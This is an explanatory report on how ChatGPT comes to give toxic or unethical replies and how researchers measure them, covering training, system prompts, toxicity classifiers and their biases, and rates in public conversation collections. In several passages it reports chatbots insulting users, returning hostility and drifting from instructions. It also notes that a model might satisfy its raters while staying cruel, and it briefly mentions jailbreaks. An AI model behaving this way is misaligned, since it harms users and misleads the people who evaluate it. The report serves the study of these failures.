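# Toxic and Unethical Replies from ChatGPT in Ordinary Conversations

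## How ChatGPT produces a reply and what counts as toxic or unethical

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by February 2026 about 900 million people were using it every week for homework, letters, recipes, computer code, companionship and other purposes. Most of its replies are civil, but users and researchers have recorded ChatGPT and similar chatbots insulting people, using slurs, demeaning whole groups, producing unwanted sexual or violent text, and giving advice that could hurt anyone who followed it.

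A *toxic reply* is rude, insulting, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit enough that it is likely to offend someone or drive them out of the conversation. An *unethical reply* encourages or assists harm, or treats people unfairly, whether or not its wording is rude. A chatbot that swears at a user over a typing mistake gives a toxic reply but does little other harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, includes the example of a cheerful advertisement for a roommate that contains no rude words but is discriminatory because it rules out white applicants. The *elicitation* of a toxic or unethical reply is whatever in the request, the settings or the earlier conversation brings it about.

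### From training text to reply

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the reply is complete. The same procedure produces both insults and apologies, with no separate store of rude phrases that an engineer could delete.

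The model first learns the probabilities in pretraining, where it practises continuing existing text, most of it written by people. GPT-6 Astra, which runs ChatGPT in late 2026, learned from more than ten trillion tokens of text, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's software collected from community sites and, where users' privacy settings allow, conversations with ChatGPT.

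Toxic text first enters a language model's training data from the web, where people are often abusive. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, examined Common Crawl and two other collections of web pages that developers use for training, and found that toxic material made up 2.1 to 4.1% of them. Their definition of toxic material also includes fraud guides and health disinformation, so the share of plainly abusive pages must be smaller.

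OpenAI filters its training text for quality and safety, which is the first chance to prevent toxic replies, but no filter catches everything. The detector that Mendu and colleagues built on an OpenAI model found 79% of the toxic pages in a test set that experts had labelled by hand, and 13% of the pages it flagged were not toxic. Even if only one token in a thousand were toxic, a training set of ten trillion tokens would contain ten billion toxic ones. A perfect filter may not be desirable either, because a model trained on text without insults would struggle to recognise one, translate one or explain to a child why it hurts. Mendu and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that overly aggressive filtering may make a model's output more toxic.

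*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out one hypothesis about what a model learns from all this text. A writer's traits, values and style persist from page to page, so working out what sort of person is writing helps to predict the next word. On this view, a model that gets good at prediction also gets good at imitating many sorts of speaker, and later training assembles a helpful assistant from fragments of them. If this is right, the model can still imitate the bullies too. The hypothesis would also explain why telling a chatbot to speak as somebody else can change its manners so quickly.

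A model that has only been pretrained may well continue an insult with another insult, because written exchanges often go that way. *Training on human feedback*, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is meant to change this. For ChatGPT, trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked different replies from better to worse. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the chatbot over repeated rounds so that its replies would score higher. If the people ranking replies mark down slurs, the chatbot becomes less likely to use them, though it can still represent and produce the words.

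Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra also generate long hidden reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, says this reasoning helps the model follow the company's policies.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models still depart from its rules. Training may lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation that hundreds of millions of users will produce. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. This last problem matters for toxicity because a model that had learned to avoid certain words, rather than contempt, could satisfy its raters and still be cruel without using those words.

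Before the user's message, the finished model receives a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that shapes the chatbot's behaviour throughout a conversation and is usually hidden from the user. OpenAI writes one for ChatGPT. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models write their own, but OpenAI's instructions take precedence where the two conflict. Changing the system prompt can have a large effect on tone without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 with a "personality system prompt update".

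A system prompt can forbid swearing, or it can let in toxic text by giving the model a foul-mouthed *assigned character*, a person or type of person to speak as. OpenAI also lets outside developers send the model a conversation containing earlier "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. An experimenter can therefore start with a chatbot that appears to have been rude already, which matters when interpreting the results.

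Each reply also depends on the earlier turns in the conversation, where a *turn* is one message from the user or the chatbot. This is how ChatGPT can refer back to the name of someone's dog, and also how a quarrel can build. People under attack tend to answer in kind, and the linguists Tantucci and Culpeper argue in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* that a model designed to emulate human conversation is pulled the same way, against its safety training. When they fed ChatGPT 4.0 the turns of real disputes over parking spaces, sustained hostility progressively led it to answer impoliteness with impoliteness.

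The length of a conversation may matter even without hostility. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues found that chatbots strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the system prompt carries less weight as the rest of the text grows. If so, an instruction there to stay polite would also lose influence.

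The subject of the conversation also seems to have an effect. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used GPT-5 to play the user in conversations with Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each subject area and measured how far Qwen's internal activity moved from the pattern typical of a helpful assistant. The activity moved little during coding and writing help, but it moved a long way when the simulated user talked through emotional troubles or asked about the AI's self-awareness, even though the user wasn't attacking the model's safeguards. Because the study measured internal activity rather than rude language, and tested Qwen rather than ChatGPT, the result is only a reason to look closely at emotional conversations.

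The last barrier is the *system-level safeguard*, a filter or monitor outside the model that checks requests or replies in the live product. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote about misuse in cybersecurity and described its overall approach as layers. These were refusals trained into the model, classifiers outside it that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, and detection of misuse after it happens.

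One layer sometimes has to make up for weaknesses in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for that August's ChatGPT update, reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in tests of disallowed sexual content. OpenAI released it with an additional system-level block on graphic erotic text and tighter limits for users it believed to be under 18. Monitoring works more slowly. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags, but it had already been live for several days.

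These layers affect how to read the evidence. OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content with the system-level safeguards switched off, so a bad reply in such a test might never have reached a user. A toxic reply that a user actually receives has got past every layer that was running.

### The main types of reply

The wording in the table is invented and deliberately mild, except for the chainsaw remark, which OpenAI gives as an example of a reply its models should not produce.

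| Type | Mild example | Toxic or unethical? |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | "How the hell should I know?" in answer to a question about train times | Toxic where it is likely to offend |
| Insult | "Only an idiot would send this cover letter." | Toxic |
| Threat | "Talk to me like that again and you'll be sorry." | Toxic |
| Attack on a group | "People from that country are lazy by nature." | Both |
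| Unwanted sexual or violent text | A request for a bedtime story brings a lingering description of a wound | Toxic |
| Harmful advice | A first-time user asks how to work a chainsaw: "Just pick it up and start cutting!" | Unethical |

Profanity is the weakest of these signs because many people swear in a friendly way, and a chatbot that swears back at a user who enjoys it doesn't offend anyone. Graphic violence belongs with sexual text because unwanted gore can drive a reader away in much the same way, and OpenAI's rules treat the two together.

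A remark can be insulting without containing a rude word. Tantucci and Culpeper separate stock insults, which are offensive by convention, from implied rudeness, which a listener has to work out from the context, as in "thank you … for ruining my day". Stock insults are much more common in human quarrels, making up 89.3% of impolite utterances in an earlier study of face-to-face disputes in religiously aggravated hate crime. Sarcasm is not necessarily gentler, since people in a small study by Culpeper tended to rate departures from the stock formulas as more impolite, other things being equal.

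### Three distinctions

The same offensive sentence can be a serious failure or exactly what the user ordered. Three questions help to tell which.

Whether a reply is toxic depends partly on whether the user requested it. In one hypothetical example from OpenAI, a short, balding computer science professor asks ChatGPT to "roast" him (mock him for fun), and the company counts a refusal as the mistake. In another, a user complains that a colleague types slowly, and ChatGPT responds with an unrequested sarcastic remark about the colleague's intelligence. Requests can also be indirect, as when someone wants a realistic pirate and must expect some swearing. A request does not excuse everything. If a pupil asks for taunts to use on a gay classmate, a reply that supplies them is still toxic, and it is also unethical because it assists the bullying.

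This report distinguishes replies in which the chatbot speaks to the user from those in which it writes a story, lyrics, a joke or a film script. If a user asks for a rap about cats with an obscenity in every line, the reply will contain a lot of profanity, but none of it will be aimed at the user. An insult addressed to the user is different because the person reading it is also its target.

Whether offensive words make a reply unacceptable depends partly on whether the chatbot is using them itself or quoting or explaining them. OpenAI gives the case of a student who wants an example of extremist propaganda and an account of why it is harmful. OpenAI accepts a reply that labels the quotation as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people, but rejects one that prints the same quotation and adds only that the slogan was common at the time. Translating a passage that the user has pasted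 in is a similar case, because the offensive content came from the user. This distinction is hard for software to make. When Mendu and colleagues trained a filter to separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it, most of its false alarms came from pages that only reported a hateful remark or a violent incident.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a fantasy story with a nasty villain, and the villain calls the hero a "snivelling coward". The insult is requested and part of the story, so ChatGPT is not insulting anyone. If the user then asks what "snivelling" means, the reply will repeat the word to explain it, which is also harmless. But if the user complains about the ending and ChatGPT answers that only a snivelling coward would want a happier one, it is insulting the user in earnest, without being asked to. A program that only counted offensive words would score all three replies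 the same.

Some cases are mixed. If the user had asked for a gentle story for a four-year-old, the villain's line would be fictional but unrequested. If the user had asked for a villain whose speeches argue persuasively for hating a real religious group, a reader could still copy the speeches out of the story and post them.

### What "ordinary conversation" means

An ordinary conversation is one in which the user makes no deliberate attempt to defeat the safeguards. This includes conversations in which a user loses their temper and swears at ChatGPT, a novelist asks for a vile villain, or a teenager asks it outright to say something rude. It also includes giving the chatbot a character to play, unless the character is a way to get round a refusal. A jailbreak, which is a request designed to make a model ignore its safety training, falls outside the definition even if it produces the same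 reply. The distinction depends on the user's intent, which a saved conversation may not reveal, so anyone sorting real conversations sometimes has to guess.

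## How toxicity is measured

Researchers read a chatbot's replies and mark the toxic ones by hand when there are only a few hundred or a few thousand. The big collections of saved conversations contain millions of turns, so for those they use a *toxicity classifier*, a program that reads a text and returns a score or a flag. The choice of classifier can double or halve the resulting toxicity figure.

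### Perspective and its closure

The best-known classifier is Perspective, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw built it. Online workers read comments, including some from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, and rated each on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label per comment and trained a neural network to predict the label from the wording.

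Perspective gives each text a *toxicity score* from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that nearly everyone recognises as an insult can score higher than a vicious remark that only some readers would understand.

Even when read as a probability, the score can mislead if toxic texts are rare. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 is right for such a collection, so that toxic texts with that score outnumber harmless ones by 4:1. In a collection where only 1% of texts are toxic, harmless texts are 99 times as common as toxic ones. The odds that a text scoring 0.8 is toxic then fall from 4:1 to 4:99, which means only about 4% of the texts with that score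 are toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or fewer than a hundred words. Jigsaw's documentation did not mention this limit. An insult after that point in a ChatGPT reply would not have affected the score unless the researcher had split the reply up first.

Google will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone product. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Nobody will be able to repeat those measurements once the service stops. The researchers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million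 pieces of text from 77 datasets to preserve a fixed point of comparison.

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers that anyone can download and keep, so that later researchers can rerun the same version. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, expect researchers to use large language models for the next round of measurements.

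### Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation service

Detoxify is a free classifier that researchers can run on their own computers, so a company can't switch it off. It otherwise closely resembles Perspective, because its makers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised. Up to ten people had rated each comment in those datasets on much the same scale. Hanu and Thewlis warn in *Detoxify* that a comment containing swear words is likely to be classified as toxic whatever its author's tone or intent. A self-deprecating joke can therefore count as abuse. Their multilingual version covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

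*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the classifier for its Moderation service. OpenAI sampled text that people typed into its own products. Annotators labelled some texts chosen at random, some that the current classifier scored highly, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. OpenAI trained a better classifier on the labels and repeated the process. Random sampling alone would have found too few examples of some categories, because only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% were hateful threats.

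OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a classifier based on GPT-4o, so results from before September 2024 come from an older one. The current classifier returns a yes-or-no flag and separate scores for thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and instructions for wrongdoing. It has no category for swearing, whereas Detoxify has an "obscenity" label but none for dangerous instructions.

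The moderation classifier's accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates how well the classifier finds harmful texts without flagging harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for harassment that includes threats. This measure tends to fall when a category is rare in the test set, so threats may have scored lower partly because there were few of them. Still, a count of sexual replies seems more reliable than a count of threatening ones.

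This service can flag a reply even when the chatbot behaved well. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If ChatGPT turns down a request for racist jokes and explains what is wrong with them, a researcher who counts flags might record the refusal as toxic. The guide also says that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so thresholds may need adjusting over time.

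### Language models as judges

A researcher can also give a language model a definition of toxicity and ask it to judge a text by that definition. This makes it easy to change the definition or include earlier turns of the conversation. However, rewording the instructions can easily change the results, so Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to publish the instructions they use.

Judges and older classifiers can be compared on *precision*, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and *recall*, the share of toxic texts that are flagged. Human labels determine which texts count as toxic. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested several tools on posts about otome games, a genre of romance games. On posts from the Chinese site Weibo, the March 2025 version of the language model DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 84% and a recall of 80%, compared with 37% and 58% for Perspective and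 41% and 12% for OpenAI's Moderation service. DeepSeek-V3 also performed much better than the other tools on Reddit posts, although it missed 43% of the toxic ones.

Other checks have also found good agreement between models and human raters. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer as human reviewers for 93.25% of 400 sampled texts. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) chose GPT-5.4-mini to label hostile posts about AI after it reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 against human labels. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

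Good overall agreement can still hide a damaging pattern of errors. Yue and Vance ran Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 1.25 million news comments that people had rated. Among comments that the human raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater, compared with the other raters, wrongly flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but accepted the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

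People say "you" more often deeper in a thread, so the error produces a false trend. Under Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, but under the human labels it fell slightly. Yue and Vance give an example. Suppose exactly 10% of comments are toxic at every depth of a thread. A judge finds 80% of them, but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top and one percentage point more at each level below. Its kappa is a respectable 0.58, yet its labels show a steady rise in toxicity that does not exist.

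This bias matters to anyone using a judge to study whether a quarrel with ChatGPT gets worse over time, because chatbots and their users constantly call each other "you". It is somewhat reassuring that Haiku did not show the bias on the study's one collection of human–chatbot dialogues. Yue and Vance's remedy is to have people label a carefully chosen sample and use those labels to correct the model's. In their tests, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend.

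Another problem is that the tool used to measure toxicity may not be independent of the model being tested. Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers used Perspective to filter training text, and researchers then used it to grade the models trained on what was left. The grading could not reveal any mistakes Perspective had made in the filtering. The same could happen if a company used one of its own models to judge another, since both might have learned to overlook the same things.

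### Turning scores into a result

A study usually has to reduce thousands of scores to a few figures. Suppose a researcher sends the same request to a chatbot five times, and the replies score 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90.

| Measure | How it works | Result for the five replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Average all the scores | 0.27 |
| Share above a threshold | Count the replies that score above a chosen level, here 0.5 | 20% |
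| Highest score | Keep only the worst reply | 0.90 |

The mean score can hide a rare but nasty reply. Four low-scoring replies and one high-scoring reply can have the same mean as five replies that all score 0.27, none of which would count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5. The share of replies above a threshold reveals the nasty reply, but it depends on the threshold the researcher chooses, and published studies have used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7.

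The highest score describes the worst reply a user might see after several attempts, so it makes any chatbot look worse than a single reply would. If one reply in ten is toxic and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of five is toxic is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For the same chatbot, the chance rises to 93% with 25 replies.

Real replies to the same request are not fully independent. If a tenth of the requests always produced toxic replies and the rest never did, five attempts would turn up a toxic reply for only 10% of requests, the same as one attempt. Most chatbots presumably fall between this extreme and full independence, so nobody can reliably calculate the rate for ordinary replies from a worst-of-five figure.

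Some experiments also report the *probability of responding*, which is the share of requests that the chatbot answers instead of refusing. The toxicity rate depends on whether refusals are counted. If a chatbot refuses 80 out of 100 requests and gives toxic answers to 10 of the other 20, the rate is 50% of answers but 10% of requests. A paper can fairly report either figure as long as it specifies which one.

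Measures based on the worst of several outputs became common through RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 test set. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023), the test set's creators took 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in two. A language model continues the first half, usually 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

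Measuring toxicity by giving a model half a sentence from a website to complete suits a model that has only been pretrained and will continue whatever text it receives. This test is less informative about ordinary use of ChatGPT, where people rarely enter such prompts.

Perspective can change without notice. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the set's prompts in February 2023, the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They then rescored the saved output of language models in HELM, a public ranking that Stanford University runs. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd out of 37 for its share of toxic text, although its text had not changed. A researcher who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model.

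### When two classifiers disagree

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) ran two tools on the same collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI's Moderation service flagged 6.05%. Both tools flagged the same 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%. The tools therefore disagreed on nearly two-thirds of the turns that at least one of them flagged.

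For every thousand messages, there were about 37 that both tools flagged, 44 that only Detoxify flagged and 23 that only Moderation flagged, so both tools flagged just over a third of the messages that either one flagged. This share was similar for the chatbot's own turns, at 38%. The tools gave the same answer for 93% of all messages, but most of that agreement came from harmless messages that neither flagged.

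The tools disagree partly because they are designed to detect different things, and partly because Zhao and colleagues counted any Detoxify score above 0.1 as toxic. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged, they found that most really were toxic. Each tool therefore missed many toxic messages that the other caught, so the combined figure was probably a better guide than either one alone.

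The choice of tool can even change which chatbot appears most toxic. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two tools to conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. Detoxify gave Claude the highest rate of toxic replies, at 6.4%, compared with 3.7% for Grok. Moderation ranked Grok highest, at 6.3%, with Claude at 3.1%. Claude's figures are less certain than the others because they came from just 946 conversations.

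### Why rare toxicity is hard to count

A classifier that makes few mistakes can still be wrong about most of the replies it flags if toxic replies are rare enough. If 100 of 10,000 replies are toxic, a classifier that catches 90% of them correctly flags 90. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless replies, that adds 198. Only 90 of the 288 flagged replies, or about 31%, are toxic.

A researcher who treated the share of flagged replies as the prevalence of toxicity would report 2.9%, almost three times the true figure. If 10% of replies were toxic, about 83% of the same tool's flags would be correct. False alarms make up a much larger share of flags for the rarest kinds of text. In a million prompts like those Markov and colleagues sampled, a tool with these error rates would catch about 150 hateful threats and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

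Accuracy, the share of all texts that a tool classifies correctly, can hide this. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in the example above. Similarly, in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, a detector called COLD was 95% accurate on the Reddit posts even though its recall was zero.

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the total. In the example, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share gives 0.88%, and dividing that by the difference between the two rates (90% minus 2%) gives the true 1%. But the correction works only if the error rates hold for the conversations being measured. Yue and Vance found that a standard correction of this kind more than doubled Haiku's false trend, because Haiku made mistakes more often in some parts of a thread than in others. Checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies by hand is slower but safer.

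### Conversations with chatbots are different from comments

People mostly state opinions on social media, but they ask chatbots questions and give them instructions. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether toxicity detection tools made for social media would work on chatbot conversations. The researchers collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an openly available chatbot, in March and April 2023. They used Perspective to screen out many that were very unlikely to be toxic, and four researchers labelled the rest by hand. About 7% of all the messages were toxic, and roughly a quarter of those were jailbreaks.

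The existing tools either missed most toxic messages or mostly flagged messages that were not toxic. OpenAI's Moderation service of the time caught 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective, at its recommended threshold of 0.7, caught 2.7%. Most of the messages they flagged were toxic (84.3% and 90.9%, respectively). HateBERT, a detector for abusive language, caught 77.3% of the toxic messages, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic.

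Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model on different datasets and compared the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100%. The model scored 42.7% when trained on a mixture of six older datasets, drawn from social media comments and other sources. It scored 72.1% when trained on ToxicChat, so the older data was a large part of the problem.

These results describe how tools from 2023 performed on users' messages, not on ChatGPT's replies. The same tools can score much higher on other material. *Optimus* (2025) reports average F1 scores of 70% for Perspective, with a lower threshold, and 74.5% for an older Moderation model on a different set of toxic texts. Even so, a tool trained on rude comments under news articles may also miss toxicity in a chatbot's replies, such as a hateful song written in a cheerful tone at a user's request.

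### Mistakes about people, quotation and language

Toxicity classifiers learn from human raters, who disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that what people called toxic was related to their own experience of harassment and to whether they belonged to a group that harassers often target. Taking a majority vote discards these differences. If three of ten raters recognise a remark as an insult to their religion and the other seven miss it, the remark enters the training data as harmless.

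Classifiers also give too much weight to words that often appear near abuse. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw responded by listing 51 identity terms and adding Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data, so that the classifier would also be trained on calm uses of these words. Similarly, an early OpenAI Moderation classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial examples in which the same negative adjectives described either groups of people or objects such as blankets. The classifier's score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

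These repairs helped but didn't remove the problem. Hartmann and colleagues review evidence that Perspective too often flags African American English and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves without hostility. It also tends to miss real hatred towards minority groups. A study of ChatGPT that relies on Perspective could therefore count a friendly reply in a user's own dialect as toxic and miss a stereotype written in formal English.

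Quotation causes trouble for similar reasons. Perspective labelled some counterspeech, which argues against hatred, as hateful. Some newer classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, let users supply written rules, which could allow quotation. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but note that whoever writes the rules then decides what toxicity means. They also want future tools to report how much people disagree about a text and to take account of who is speaking and to whom, which would require more personal information about users and so create privacy risks.

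Automated toxicity scores have been too high in some languages and too low in others. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 when the same insult in English scored 0.97. OpenAI says its 2024 Moderation model improved on the previous one in 98% of the 40 languages it tested, with Telugu, Bengali and Marathi gaining the most. Language models used as judges also seem to have narrowed the gap. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, GPT-4o-mini classified 98.7% of English test sentences and 93.3% of Tamil ones correctly, though it still made about five times as many mistakes in Tamil.

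Tools that look for offensive language have the most difficulty with harmful replies that are politely worded. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate that depends on background knowledge instead of open insults. Harmful advice can also go undetected. OpenAI's Moderation service now has a category for instructions for committing illegal acts, but the careless chainsaw advice described earlier doesn't fit it because it breaks no law. To catch a reply like that, a person or a model judge has to assess what would happen to someone who followed it.

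## How often toxic replies appear in real conversations

Classifiers flagged between 1.4% and 6.6% of replies in the two main public collections of conversations with OpenAI's models. The rate depends on the users and the classifier. Much of the flagged text seems to come from stories, often sexual ones, that users had asked for. One collection ends in April 2024 and the ChatGPT part of the other ends in August 2025, so neither covers the models of late 2026.

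### Conversations on free research sites

Zhao and colleagues built WildChat by giving people free use of OpenAI's models in exchange for the transcripts. They put two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users needed no account, but they had to agree twice that the researchers could publish what they wrote. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, the researchers collected 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, with the largest numbers in the United States, Russia and China. About three-quarters of the conversations were with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both chatbots used the models OpenAI rents to developers, so any filter OpenAI ran only on the ChatGPT website would not have blocked their replies.

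Detoxify flagged 3.91% of the replies and OpenAI's Moderation service flagged 5.18%, while 2.50% were flagged by both. At least one tool flagged 6.58% of the replies, or about 174,000, compared with 10.46% of the users' messages.

Of the user messages that Moderation flagged, 88.51% were sexual. Across the whole collection, the tool flagged only 0.70% of turns as harassment and 0.14% as hate. The harassment category would include ChatGPT insulting its user, but also one character insulting another in a story. Detoxify labelled 2.80% of turns as insults, four times Moderation's figure for harassment. The flags don't show what fraction of these turns were insults that ChatGPT aimed at a user without being asked.

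The rate of toxic replies fell during the study. In April and May 2023, the tools flagged a larger share of replies than of user messages, which can happen when a mildly worded request produces an explicit story. After June, the share of toxic replies dropped sharply and then kept falling. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to OpenAI's update to its models on 27 June. But the researchers also suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October to save money, and some of its users presumably left. That could explain part of the sudden drop, but not why the rate kept falling after GPT-4 returned.

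Some of the toxic replies came from jailbreaks, which fall outside ordinary conversation. Zhao and colleagues searched for seven jailbreak texts circulating online and found 9,845 uses of them. Depending on the text, between 16% and 71% of uses produced a flagged reply. That works out to about 5,100 replies, or 3% of all flagged replies. The true share is certainly higher, because people also used other jailbreaks and a successful one can affect every later reply in the conversation.

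LMSYS-Chat-1M is another collection from a free website, but its million conversations involve 25 models, so it does not measure ChatGPT in particular. Part of the site is an arena where visitors compare answers from anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh suspect that this game-like setting changes what people type (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026).

Zhao and colleagues ran Moderation on 1,000 random examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and it flagged 4.12% of the replies and 3.08% of the user messages. If those examples were conversations of average length, they contained about 2,000 replies, and chance alone could have put the reply figure between roughly 3% and 5%. Replies within a conversation also tend to resemble each other, which widens that range. The 4.12% is therefore not clearly different from the 5.18% that the same tool flagged in WildChat.

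### Conversations that users chose to share

People may behave differently with a research chatbot because they have been told that strangers may read the transcript. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting conversations that had already taken place. ChatGPT and its competitors let users share a conversation through a public web link. The researchers searched for these links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and opened each one with an automated browser. They then removed names, phone numbers and other personal details.

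The result, ShareChat (December 2025), contains 142,808 conversations in 95 languages, 72% of them with ChatGPT. The rest are with Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web. Yan and colleagues used the same two tools as the WildChat study, with the same settings.

| Chatbot | Conversations | Replies flagged by Detoxify | Replies flagged by Moderation | User messages flagged by Detoxify | User messages flagged by Moderation |
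|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude | 946 | 6.4% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| All | 142,808 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 2.9% |

ChatGPT's users were about three times as likely as ChatGPT to write something toxic when measured with Detoxify, but almost equally likely when measured with Moderation. The most likely reason is that users swear more than ChatGPT does, which raises Detoxify's count much more than Moderation's. Moderation also flags sexual or violent scenes that contain no swearing.

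Language may also explain some of the gap between the tools. Detoxify works in only a few languages, so Yan and colleagues had to leave out more than a quarter of the conversations when they used it. Detoxify does not cover Japanese, the second most common language in ShareChat.

The table is a poor guide to which chatbot is least toxic. Claude's sample contains at most 4,251 replies, so Moderation can have flagged only about 130 of them, and a few long role-plays could account for most of those. Perplexity has the lowest rates under both tools, but 63.3% of what its users wrote was requests for information, and people who use a chatbot as a search engine don't ask for many stories. Moderation flagged Grok's replies considerably more often than its users' messages. Either Grok adds toxicity of its own, or its users are good at getting explicit text with innocent-looking requests.

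The Grok conversations also start later, in December 2024, while ChatGPT's run from May 2023 to August 2025. OpenAI replaced the underlying model several times in that period, so the 1.4% and 2.9% are averages over all of those models. ShareChat records which model ChatGPT was using, so a researcher could calculate separate rates for each model, which would be more useful.

### Who is missing from each collection

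OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 2.9% of ChatGPT's replies in ShareChat, compared with 5.18% in WildChat. Better models may explain part of the difference, and so may the new classifier OpenAI introduced for the tool in September 2024. But the two collections also attracted very different conversations.

Zhao and colleagues note that a free chatbot that needs no account appeals to people who want to write things they would not put under their own name. They add that someone had posted links to their chatbots in various Reddit communities, which may have brought in many users from the same few places. Gupta and colleagues suggest that others may have come because their country blocks ChatGPT, they could not pay for it, or they wanted to test the limits with explicit requests.

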